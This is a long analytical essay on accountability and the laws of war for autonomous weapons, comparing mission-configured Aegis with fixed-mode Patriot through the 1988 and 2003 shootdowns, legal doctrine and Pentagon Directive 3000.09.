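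Matthias's argument does not apply directly to Aegis or Patriot as Calfee and Hawley describe them, because doctrine statements and Patriot's automatic logic apply set conditions and do not learn new ones. After an accident, investigators can work out which conditions the track met, and a person chose each of those conditions. Sparrow's argument applies more easily, because a commander who switches on Patriot's automatic mode does not choose the individual target. But the commander does choose the mode and the place, and can know that friendly aircraft will be nearby.

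People may fail to foresee the situation, such as a jet with a dead transponder descending like a missile. The question is then who was better placed to foresee it. A watch team knows which aircraft are due back that night, so it is easier to blame the team for ignoring them than to blame an engineer who wrote a general rule for future wars. But the engineer had far longer to test the rule. Patriot's designers could have foreseen that some friendly aircraft would fit its broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Army officials could also have foreseen, before the invasion, that coalition jets would be landing near the batteries.

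The opposite danger is that blame falls on someone who could do very little. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator can absorb the blame for a crash and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Douer and Meyer see this risk when designers keep a human in the loop to handle unexpected events but the human has no means of handling them. They also describe "double binds", in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out.

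A Patriot operator in automatic mode fits both ideas fairly well, because the operator has a duty to catch the system's mistakes but few ways to do it.

### Who faced consequences after 1988 and 2003

After the loss of the F-18, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this unwarranted. In his view, the Patriot crews in both 2003 shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, in units where commanders encouraged a widespread but exaggerated belief in the system's reliability. He does not say whether the tactical director received the reprimand.

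The case fits Elish's idea closely but not perfectly. The tactical director's own order launched the missile, and it was reasonable to expect him to know which mode his batteries were in. But the board faulted him for failing to stop the missile after launch, although his screen had indicated that it was flying towards a ballistic missile. Other people had chosen the automatic mode and the standby procedure that caused his order to launch the missile.

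The crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have fared better. US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures. Operators of a fixed-mode weapon have a strong defence when they follow procedures, because other people wrote both the weapon's logic and the drills for using it. That defence protects the individual but draws attention away from whether the procedures were any good. The British inquiry did examine this, and faulted both the software and the planning.

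The United States disciplined no one over the Vincennes, although the crew's own reports about the airliner were wrong. The Navy later decorated the ship's captain for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families, without accepting legal liability, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

The Aegis crew had more control over their weapon than the Patriot crews, but the only person known to have faced a formal reprimand worked with Patriot, the fixed-mode system. Three outcomes cannot establish a pattern, and the interface is a poor explanation for them because the cases differed in other ways. The Navy and the Army ran separate inquiries 15 years apart. The victims were foreign civilians in one case, allied aircrew in another and an American pilot in the third. Iran's lawsuit also gave the US government reason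 not to find its officers at fault.

### Criminal liability

The law of war mostly leaves friendly fire to military discipline, so among these shootdowns only Iran Air 655 raises a serious question about war crimes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) lists four things that a prosecutor must establish and connect to a particular person: a serious violation of the law, conduct that caused it, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised form of participation, such as aiding the crime.

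State of mind is the hardest to prove. Few people would deliberately program a weapon to attack civilians. Boulanin and colleagues expect that most unlawful harm from autonomous weapons will come from users who failed to take precautions, such as by not checking what else was in the area. The treaties on the conduct of war do not clearly make that failure a war crime on its own. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the failure can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but some states have not adopted that crime in their national law.

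Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that the accused acted "wilfully". States disagree about whether the term includes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) or negligence (missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed).

How much the interface matters depends on that dispute. If "wilfully" means only direct intent, an officer who carelessly writes a rule that covers airliners is about as safe from prosecution as the engineer who designed the console. If it includes recklessness, the officer is much more exposed to prosecution, because the officer wrote the rule during the conflict for a particular place, and the ship's records may show that he or she knew about a civil air route and did not exclude it.

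Designers are harder to prosecute however the law is read. A war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, and designers may have finished their work before the war began. They would also rarely have the necessary intent and knowledge, and the Rome Statute's rule on aiding a crime covers people who act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Some states and experts still want developers to answer for unlawful harm, because design choices can make it harder for an operator to obey the law. Boulanin and colleagues think this may require new rules specifically for developers.

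A fixed-mode design therefore gives the most important decisions to the people who are hardest to hold criminally responsible. Others can still be liable. For example, a commander who leaves a battery in automatic mode beside a busy air route, knowing that it sometimes misidentifies aircraft as missiles, could be reckless even if they wrote none of its rules.

### Command responsibility

To hold a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes, a prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit a crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. A weapon does not count as a subordinate, because only people can commit war crimes. A commander can therefore be liable on this basis only if a human subordinate used the weapon criminally.

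The captain of an Aegis ship can read the active doctrine statements. If one is plainly unlawful, the captain cannot easily claim ignorance or explain why nobody checked. A Patriot commander has less to read because the crew's main choice is the mode. The commander often makes that choice and would then answer for his or her own order, so the prosecutor would not need to rely on command responsibility.

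Command responsibility has a weakness that affects mission-configured weapons in particular. If carelessly writing a rule is not a crime, a captain who carelessly approves it has failed to prevent only a mistake, which the doctrine does not cover. The navy could still dismiss or reprimand the captain, since military discipline can punish poor judgement without proof of a war crime. Boulanin and colleagues ask states to clarify how command responsibility applies when a subordinate deploys an autonomous weapon.

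### State responsibility

A state is responsible for any breach of the law of war by its armed forces, including failures to act. This responsibility does not depend on proof that an individual had criminal intent. Aegis and Patriot crews are both agents of the United States, so whether the crew or the designer set the rules makes little difference to state responsibility. The United States has taken the view that a state is responsible for violations that result from inadequate supervision or training.

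However, the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted disagreed about when a state's duty to take feasible precautions begins. Some said it begins when the state designs or buys a weapon, while others said it begins only with military operations. On either view, the duty would cover writing a doctrine statement on a deployed warship, which is part of an operation, and deciding to deploy Patriot and use its automatic mode. It would cover approving Patriot's built-in logic only on the first view.

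A state could try to avoid responsibility by arguing that it committed no breach and that an unforeseen event caused the accident. Or it could admit the violation but plead *force majeure*, an event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to comply. That plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk. Boulanin and colleagues report that a state would normally be responsible for harm its agents could reasonably have foreseen, but might not be responsible for a "true accident".

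Fixed logic may leave a state less room to argue that a failure was unforeseen, because every battery uses the same software and its faults can show up in testing. Hawley writes that some operational tests before 2003 produced the same kinds of incident as the later shootdowns, and that the Army did not act on them. A rule that a crew wrote the night before has no test record, so a government could more plausibly call the rule's failure unforeseen. Critics could reply that the government chose to let crews write untested rules.

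Some legal scholars would avoid the argument by making states strictly liable, so that they owe compensation for unlawful harm even if no one was at fault. Victims would not need to find out who wrote the rule. Strict liability would also give states a reason to keep these weapons in restricted and controlled surroundings.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Devitt argues that people can address the gap by taking responsibility for an engagement before it happens. She compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would record what an autonomous weapon may do in situations that develop too fast for them to follow, or so slowly that nobody could keep paying attention.

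Training can speed up a soldier's reactions to some extent, but Devitt thinks nobody can deliberate faster on demand. Deliberation therefore has to happen earlier. Before signing a directive, commanders would work with the system in trials and exercises. Simulators would slow down a fast system so commanders could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so they could see a long mission in a short time. The directive would serve as a contract that lawyers could review after an incident.

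The medical comparison is weaker than it looks because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander uses the directive to decide what may happen to other people, who never agreed to it. The directive can show that the commander thought carefully about the risk, but it cannot make the risk acceptable to an airline passenger. Devitt presents the directive as a method to explore and does not set legal requirements for it. She also accepts that a contract may not explain every action if a system behaves in ways nobody designed, and that whether autonomous systems are predictable enough is still an open question.

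An Army commander could sign a directive stating when a Patriot battery may use automatic mode, for which threats and why, even without an Aegis-style interface. The directive would improve accountability by improving the organisation's records and planning. The interface would still limit what the commander could promise, since a directive to exclude high-flying aircraft would be useless if the system gave the crew no way to do so.

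In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal, to replace "control" with "command". They argue that "meaningful human control" suggests a person who manages every detail, which becomes unrealistic as machines gain autonomy. In Australian doctrine, command combines responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out the method. They are cautious about extending this model to machines, and they answer both yes and no on whether several of its principles apply.

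Mission command works among people partly because subordinates can understand a commander's purpose, object to an order and answer for their own decisions. A weapon can do none of these in the sense that accountability requires. If a commander delegates to a weapon as they would to a lieutenant, the responsibility the lieutenant would have taken on either stays with the commander or disappears.

Mission-style orders are supposed to say what to achieve but not how. An Aegis doctrine statement specifies exactly which tracks the ship should fire at, so in that respect writing one is closer to detailed control than to command. Unexpectedly, switching Patriot to automatic is more like mission command, because the commander sets a general task and leaves the method to the system. But the commander has less reason to trust the system, having had no part in deciding how it assesses a track.

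In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) places responsibility on people. He argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He concludes that commanders should answer for the missions they authorise, including "unintended engagements", in which the weapon hits something they did not mean to attack.

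Deveraux expects accidents with any new weapon, and he does not mean that the Army should dismiss a commander after every mistake. The possible causes he cites include faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence and enemy action. He wants the Pentagon to require investigations of the whole mission by teams that include people who understand the technology. He also wants it to share the lessons with everyone who develops the weapons or trains people to use them, possibly through a database like the one it keeps for aviation accidents.

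This is the most practical of the three proposals, and it would have helped in 2003. If an investigation had to cover the whole mission, investigators would find it harder to stop at the tactical director without asking who had adopted the standby procedure. A shared database might also have alerted the crews to the earlier test incidents.

Deveraux's general claim about control is less useful. If humans control every weapon they designed and deployed, then a Patriot crew in automatic mode has control, and so does somebody who laid a landmine ten years ago. The claim establishes that some human is responsible, but not whether it is the designer, the commander or the operator. It also gives no basis for distinguishing a commander who set the limits of a mission from one who had to accept limits set at the factory. He leaves those questions to investigators, who would judge each case on its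 circumstances.

### Does configuring close the gap?

A mission-configured weapon can leave better evidence of what its crew intended than a fixed-mode weapon can. If the system stores each rule, who wrote it and when it was activated, investigators can check whether the rule worked as its author intended. When a Patriot battery fires automatically, its records can show who selected the mode, but little about which targets that person had in mind.

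A stored rule is still incomplete evidence of intent because it contains the conditions but not the reasons for them. An officer who set no altitude ceiling might have considered high-flying jets and judged a diving missile to be the greater danger, which might be defensible, or might have overlooked the jets. A navy could ask officers to record their reasons in a sentence or two, much as Devitt's directive would, and the Army could ask the same of a commander who orders automatic mode.

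Rules can also combine in ways that no author intended. Suppose an officer writes a weapons statement telling the ship to fire automatically at any track that is identified as hostile, is within 20 km and is closing at more than 200 metres per second. At that time only officers can label a track hostile, and they do so after a radio warning. To save time, a different officer on the next watch writes an identification statement that labels a track hostile if it leaves the civil air corridor, turns towards the ship and gives no encrypted reply. An airliner then leaves the corridor and turns towards the ship to avoid a thunderstorm. It has no encrypted transponder, so the system labels it hostile and the ship fires.

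The first officer relied on a human check that existed when the rule was written, and the second officer changed only a label. Both contributed to the shot, and both score 1 on the 1/(N+1) measure, but it is possible that neither foresaw it. Six active statements make 15 pairs that could interact like this, not counting groups of three or more.

Whether the second officer deserves blame depends on what the console could do and what the training covered. If the console listed every weapons statement that used the "hostile" label, the officer should have read the list. If the crew could have replayed the previous day's air traffic against the combined rules, somebody should have done so. If neither was possible, and nobody had taught the officer that labels could trigger weapons, most of the blame belongs to the designers and to the navy that accepted their work. Designers who let crews write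 rules still have a duty to warn them about dangerous combinations.

Fixed-mode weapons can also have this problem. In 2003, automatic mode and standby launchers combined badly on a system with very few settings. But the designers of a fixed-mode weapon can test its few combinations of settings before anyone uses it, so they have less excuse for missing a dangerous one. The crew of a mission-configured weapon creates new combinations at sea, and the maker can argue that it never saw them.

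Configuring therefore makes it easier to find out who decided what, but it can also make operators look more responsible than they were. If a rule has an officer's name on it, an inquiry could easily blame that officer and look no further. The midnight sailor could face the same problem if the navy required each new watch to sign for the rules it inherits. That would be fair if the sailor had time to read the rules, understood how they worked together and could switch off a doubtful one. Otherwise, signing would only add another person to blame for rules that somebody else wrote.

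## Which design makes it easier to obey the laws of war?

Most of the law on targeting applies before an attack, when the people about to carry it out must judge whether it would be lawful. A mission-configured design makes it easier to turn that judgement into limits on the weapon, while a fixed-mode design makes it easier for lawyers to check the weapon before a war. Under either design, the judgement can become outdated while the weapon is active.

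The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty does not directly bind American Aegis and Patriot crews. But as Boulanin and colleagues explain, its rules on the conduct of hostilities generally count as customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

### Whose judgement the law requires

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States disagree about whether one person must make the whole decision. Some want a single commander to make it, usually the one who authorises the weapon's activation, because that person is best placed to assess the circumstances. Others accept that several people in the chain of command can share the decision, as long as it is clear who decides what.

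Fixed-mode designs are hard to reconcile with either view. The engineers who wrote Patriot's automatic logic were not planning an attack or serving in a chain of command. A commander who selects automatic mode therefore has to adopt their logic as his or her own judgement, and must know roughly what the system will fire at to do so. An officer who writes a doctrine statement already knows what it is meant to cover, although training could give a Patriot commander much of the same knowledge.

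### Distinction

Articles 48, 51(2) and 52(1) require parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from lawful targets. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker therefore has to judge both the object itself and the military advantage of attacking it at that time.

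For a few kinds of target, such as incoming missiles, a designer can make much of the legal assessment years ahead, because stopping one nearly always helps the defender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Patriot's ballistic missile mode fits that limit in principle, but the 2003 shootdowns showed that its software can mistake a friendly fighter jet for a missile. Although the rule of distinction does not protect friendly fighter jets, the software could make the same mistake with an airliner, which the rule does protect.

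An Aegis crew can reduce this risk by excluding a civil air corridor from automatic fire. But a crew that is free to write rules could write an unlawful one. Some states presume that any person or object inside a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. Critics doubt that location alone can justify an attack, and the law requires attackers to presume that people are civilians in case of doubt. If an interface let operators define an area without specifying a target type, they could quickly program the weapon to treat everyone and everything inside it as a legitimate target. A weapon with fixed anti-missile logic does not give them that option.

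Area settings may also conflict with Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. According to Boulanin and colleagues, states still need to clarify whether this rule prevents a user from sending an autonomous weapon after several separate targets in one mission. If it does, the user might have to authorise each target separately.

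### Proportionality

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. Boulanin and colleagues argue that neither is easy to quantify and that no fixed number can express how much advantage justifies how much harm. Military advantage also depends on the wider plan. For example, destroying a radar may be very valuable if bombers will cross its coverage tonight, but nearly worthless if the air campaign ended yesterday.

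Attackers make this comparison before an attack, using the information they have at the time. An attack does not become unlawful merely because it kills more civilians than a careful commander expected.

With either type of interface, the commander must weigh military advantage against risk to civilians, but a mission-configured one lets an operator apply the decision through the weapon's settings. If the commander decides that destroying a radar justifies a small risk to passing traffic but not to a nearby village, the operator can set an attack area that excludes the village. With a fixed-mode weapon, the commander can act on the same decision only by choosing whether, when and where to launch.

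This limitation probably matters less in air defence. When a battery shoots down a missile aimed at a city, falling debris may hurt people, but the missile would nearly always have hurt more, so designers can reasonably assume that it would. Attacks on radars, bridges and headquarters vary too much for designers to make a similar assumption.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 contains the most detailed duties. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Article 57(2)(a) covers planning, including the duties to verify targets and choose means that keep civilian harm low. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm may be excessive.

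"Feasible" precautions are those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. Giving operators more settings therefore makes more precautions feasible. If operators could have shortened a weapon's search from six hours to 30 minutes without any military disadvantage, leaving it at six hours would probably not satisfy Article 57. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states make a similar argument, that autonomy may make precautions easier but also demands more of the people who use it.

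A crew with a fixed-mode weapon has fewer settings to get wrong. But its commanders still have the duty, because using that weapon when a more controllable one is available is also a choice of means.

### A worked example: a radar beside a road

This example and its numbers are invented. An army wants to destroy an enemy air defence radar beside a road that carries 20 civilian vehicles an hour. It has a loitering munition that homes in on radar transmissions and can fly for six hours. The enemy switches the radar on only occasionally, so the munition may have to circle for a while before it detects a signal.

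If the operator limits the search to 30 minutes, about 10 civilian vehicles will pass the radar while the munition could strike. With a six-hour limit, about 120 will pass.

Most of those vehicles would be in no danger at the moment of impact. Suppose the explosion could harm anyone on a 200-metre stretch of road, and traffic moves at 60 km/h. Each vehicle then spends 12 seconds on the stretch. If 20 vehicles pass each hour and no two are on the stretch at once, it is occupied for 240 seconds of every hour. A strike at a random moment therefore has about a 1 in 15 chance of endangering a vehicle, whether it comes after ten minutes or five hours.

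The longer limit is still riskier because the munition has more time to find the radar, which makes a strike more likely, and traffic has more time to change. If a checkpoint opens nearby and five vehicles queue on the stretch, a strike would endanger all five, which is 75 times the previous average of one-fifteenth of a vehicle.

The table shows how an operator might configure the munition and which decisions would remain with the user if it had only a fixed anti-radar mode.

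| Setting | Example | Duty it mainly serves | What the user still decides in a fixed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Signals from one model of military radar | Distinction, Articles 48 and 52(2) | Nothing; the designer chose the signals |
| Area | Within 1 km of the radar's last known position | Distinction and proportionality, Articles 51(4) and 51(5)(b) | Where to launch |
| Time | 30 minutes | Proportionality and precautions, Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a) | When to launch |
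| Number of attacks | One strike, even if the army sends three munitions | Proportionality, Article 51(5)(b) | How many munitions to launch |
| Conditions for aborting | The operator's order, or loss of the radio link | Precautions, Article 57(2)(b) | Nothing, unless the designer included an abort command |

The settings can partly compensate for one another. A target list that covered every kind of radar would let the munition strike an airport's air traffic control radar, but the 1 km area would prevent this if the airport were 20 km away. Without the limit on strikes, the other two munitions could search for more radars after the first had destroyed its target, and nobody would have considered who lived near those radars.

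In the fixed mode, the munition attacks any radar on the designer's list until its fuel runs out. The commander can still reduce the danger by launching at night. If the road carries only two vehicles an hour then, launching at 10 p.m. would cut the six-hour total from about 120 vehicles to 12, close to the figure for a 30-minute search by day. The commander could also launch from so far away that the munition arrived with only 30 minutes of fuel, but it would first fly over other places for five and a half hours and might detect a radar there. Launching from far away is a crude substitute for a time limit, much as keeping Patriot's launchers on standby was a crude substitute for a setting between its two modes.

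A careful commander could therefore use the fixed mode lawfully, and mission configuration would not stop an operator from carelessly setting a six-hour search beside a busy road. With either interface, someone has to think to ask how much traffic the road carries and find out through reconnaissance.

### When the facts change after launch

The operator may choose sensible limits and then learn that something has changed. A bus full of passengers might break down beside the radar, making the expected harm excessive. Friendly troops might capture the radar, so that it is no longer a military objective for their own side. Or the air force might cancel the raid that made the radar worth destroying, which no sensor on board could detect, leaving little advantage to justify the risk to drivers. In each case, the munition would keep applying settings that the commander would no longer choose.

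A time limit works partly by restricting how long a weapon can act on the commander's original judgement. If the chance of a change that would make the strike unlawful is 5 per cent per hour, the total chance is about 2.5 per cent over 30 minutes and 26 per cent over six hours. The real rate varies, but the risk still builds up over time. This is why Boulanin and colleagues want human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

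The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but it is unclear what this requires if nobody is watching. Some states infer that someone must keep watching, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the duty by looking away. Other states reply that the law requires only what is feasible. They point out that a general duty to supervise could make "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, because nobody can recall one after launch.

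Interpretations also differ on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is then in danger. Another interpretation is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

If the attack on the radar begins at activation, it lasts for the whole six-hour search, and the duty to cancel it applies throughout. A later starting point is not necessarily more lenient, because if the attack begins only when the munition selects the radar in the fifth hour, the commander assessed the circumstances long before the attack started.

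An operator with a radio link could respond to the broken-down bus by pausing the munition and resuming later, which might count as suspending a single attack. Changing the target profile, for example to a different kind of radar, might begin a new attack, which Boulanin and colleagues say would presumably need a new legal assessment. An Aegis crew that rewrites a doctrine statement under fire may also need a new assessment. Changing a weapon's rules during a mission helps a crew respond to new facts, but it can also require legal assessments when the crew has the least time to make them.

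### How close to the attack must a person judge?

As of 2021, some states, including the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia, saw this mainly as a question about technology, according to Boulanin and colleagues. In their view, nobody needs to supervise a weapon after activation if users can predict that it will identify targets accurately and as they intend in a particular place. Where the surroundings are too complicated, supervision makes up for the weapon's technical limits. Supporters of this view cite air defence, where an automated system may sometimes take precautions better than a person can. The Dutch government has defended a related position, that commanders exercise human control when they plan an attack.

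In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch position as too permissive. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots. They accept that planning may be enough for a target commanders have already located, but argue that it is not enough for targets the weapon finds along the way, especially if it loiters, because the conditions that justified the launch may change before it finds a target.

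They propose that a human should normally choose each target, either alone or from a list that software suggests. Weaker control would need an internationally agreed exception:

- For targets chosen during planning, or in places without civilians such as deserts and the high seas, a program could select the target if a human approved the attack.
- For the defence of occupied sites and vehicles, a human could supervise with the power to veto. Their examples include Phalanx, the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, and Israel's Iron Dome.

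They would not allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation. Aegis and Patriot could probably still use automatic mode for defence if someone was watching. The loitering munition could not search unsupervised for even 30 minutes, however carefully the operator had configured it. Their scheme takes account of the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities, but not of who set the conditions for firing.

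Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article by a legal adviser at the ICRC, also calls for control during the attack. It suggests that militaries may need to design autonomous weapons to work at human speed, so that people can intervene. This could suit the loitering munition, which could circle for another minute while an operator checked the road, but not a ship with 30 seconds to stop a missile.

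In ordinary cases the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both expect users to foresee whether a weapon will have unlawful effects. Boulanin and colleagues report that the dominant view among states is that the more changeable the surroundings and the more civilians they are likely to contain, the closer to the attack this judgement must be made. By that standard, rules a crew wrote the evening before might be enough for a ship alone in the open ocean, but not for one beside a busy air route.

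This position is the most convincing because an assessment of proportionality is useful only if it fits the circumstances in which the weapon strikes. It also supports a mission-configured design, since the crew, unlike the designer, can update the rules in the evening.

The underlying disagreement would matter most if a machine could make these assessments better than people. Those who see the law as a way to prevent unlawful effects would then have good reason to let the machine decide, while those who believe the law requires human value judgements would still object, even if the machine killed fewer civilians.

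### Does human approval protect civilians?

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, argues that people expect too much from human approval at the moment of firing. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops deliberately attacked people they had mistaken for enemies.

In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw people digging and moving rocks near a place the enemy had attacked from before. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been using metal sickles to cut grass for their animals.

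In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, but this did not prevent a mistaken attack. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present. Although many humans were in the loop, the troops on the ground who were making the decision never learned this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

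Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar failure but draws a different conclusion. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised his men to fire after snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to the enemy. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he argues that a person should still make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend.

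He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. The shootdowns over Kuwait, Iraq, the Gulf and the Red Sea are a reason for some caution about airspace, which can also be full of aircraft that are easy to misidentify.

CNA recommends making more of the important decisions earlier. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave more consideration to civilians when planning operations. For example, it placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. It also studied normal daily life in an area, which made soldiers less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness.

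This is good evidence that decisions made before a mission can protect civilians, which is the main promise of mission-configured design. But soldiers still made the final decisions in these operations, so the result does not show that planning can replace their judgement. The improvement came from better guidance, training and reconnaissance, and did not require a new weapon interface. An army could provide all three to the crews of a fixed-mode weapon.

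CNA also points out that honest mistakes are not war crimes, so a force can obey the law and still kill many civilians. It suggests that if autonomous weapons hit the wrong targets less often than other weapons do, using them might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57. This is a fair argument for comparing error rates, but only on similar missions in similar surroundings. There are no such figures for Aegis and Patriot, and a low error rate against missiles over the sea would be little help in predicting the error rate against a radar beside a road.

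### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers may review a weapon long before an operator enters a setting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is debatable whether this duty binds states outside the Protocol, but the United States set up its own review process in 1974. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues found that relatively few states were known to conduct regular reviews, and states had no agreed method for them.

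A fixed mode is easier to review because every unit uses the same built-in logic, so lawyers and engineers can examine it once. They need to review it again if the military substantially modifies the weapon, the state accepts a relevant new legal obligation, or new information emerges about how the weapon performs. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 seem to be information of this kind.

Even so, a reviewer can seldom approve a fixed mode for every situation. An anti-radar mode might be lawful in an empty desert but not beside a motorway. Some reviewers therefore approve autonomous weapons only under stated conditions, in what practitioners call "yellow-lighted" reviews. Reviewers also have no standard pass mark for accuracy. Practitioners told Boulanin and colleagues that the decision on a weapon that failed to identify its target 5 per cent of the time would depend on the case.

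A configurable weapon gives reviewers far more to examine. If the loitering munition had five settings with ten possible values each, an operator could choose among 100,000 combinations. Reviewers cannot study each one, so they have to assess the range of settings the interface permits. They might approve searches of up to two hours, for example, and prohibit "any radar" as a target type. Technical testing can show how the weapon behaves within those limits, but not whether a particular attack would be proportionate.

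Some states, including the United States, do not regard the targeting rules as decisive in these reviews. They argue that people can use most weapons lawfully or unlawfully, and that the user is responsible for following the rules. Boulanin and colleagues question whether an autonomous weapon's review can be separated so strictly from its use, because designers make part of the targeting judgement in advance. Their objection is strongest for fixed modes, because the crew cannot change the built-in criteria. If those criteria would classify an airliner as a target, a review may be the last chance to correct them before the weapon reaches a crew.

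A configurable weapon shifts more of the legal work from the review to the mission. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues have little doubt that advisers need to be available when people program the mission. But they warn that advisers may not have time to consult a technical expert, and so need technical training.

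## What do current rules require of the interface?

No treaty in force sets requirements for an autonomous weapon's controls. The law of war governs attacks and their effects, and lets each state decide on displays and settings. A Reuters report of March 2026, carried by ThePrint, described binding international standards specific to these weapons as virtually non-existent. More detailed requirements appear in national policies, which a government can change on its own, and in proposals that states are discussing at the United Nations.

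### What the Pentagon requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets its policy in Directive 3000.09, which American forces have to follow as an internal order. The 2023 text makes three demands on the interface of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly indicates which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.
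- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

A separate clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

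Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive in 2012, writes in the commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that the limit on area was new in 2023. The older version required only a limit on time. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that another requirement was loosened. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as the directive requires, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

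The directive also requires each service to certify that its operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the relevant doctrine and tactics. The service must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions. If Patriot crews still rotate out of their jobs as quickly as Hawley reported in 2017, the Army may struggle to give them that understanding, even if it certifies their training.

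### Which demands call for mission settings

| Demand | Fixed-mode design | Mission-configured design |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators readily understand the interface | Few modes to learn, but the logic behind them may stay hidden | Authors know their own rules; everyone has to learn how rules combine |
| Feedback on status | Display shows the mode and which launchers are ready | Display also has to show every active rule and what it covers |
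| Procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Operator switches whole modes | Operator can also switch single rules |
| Engagements stay within the intended time and area | Built-in limits have to suit the mission, or the weapon has to stop and ask | Operator enters the limits |

Either design can meet the first three requirements. In 2003, a warning that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have saved the Navy F-18. Such a warning closely matches the directive's example of an understandable interface, and Patriot could have provided it without any new settings.

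A mission-configured system needs a more elaborate display than a fixed-mode system to meet the same requirements, because the word "automatic" gives the operator much less information when several doctrine statements are active.

The clause on time and area comes closest to requiring mission settings. A Patriot battery can largely satisfy it without them, because an interceptor's flight is short and the commander chooses where to put the battery. The clause is harder to satisfy with the loitering munition in the radar example. If the commander wants a 30-minute search and the munition always searches for six hours, it does not match the commander's intentions unless it can stop after 30 minutes and prompt for instructions.

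It makes more sense to apply the clause by starting from what the mission needs and checking whether the weapon can keep to it. A lawyer for the manufacturer might argue instead that a commander who launches a munition knowing it flies for six hours must have intended six hours. Almost any weapon would then comply if its user knew how long it could fly, so the clause would achieve very little. The clause also matters here only if an engagement includes the search for a target. If an engagement began only when the munition picked a target, the five hours of circling beforehand would fall outside it. Scharre's conclusion about unbounded weapons assumes that the search is included.

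The directive does not specify who has to set the limits. An engineering team could build in a 30-minute search limit, which would suit a commander who wanted 30 minutes. Mission settings are necessary only when one type of weapon has to serve missions that need different limits.

### Development and employment

Deveraux criticises the directive for governing how the Pentagon develops autonomous weapons while giving little guidance on how forces should use them. The criticism is fair, though the directive formally covers their use. It instructs combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, to use these weapons in ways that fit their design, testing, operator training and approval. Commanders must also take appropriate care under the law of war and the rules of engagement, and include the weapons in mission planning "as appropriate".

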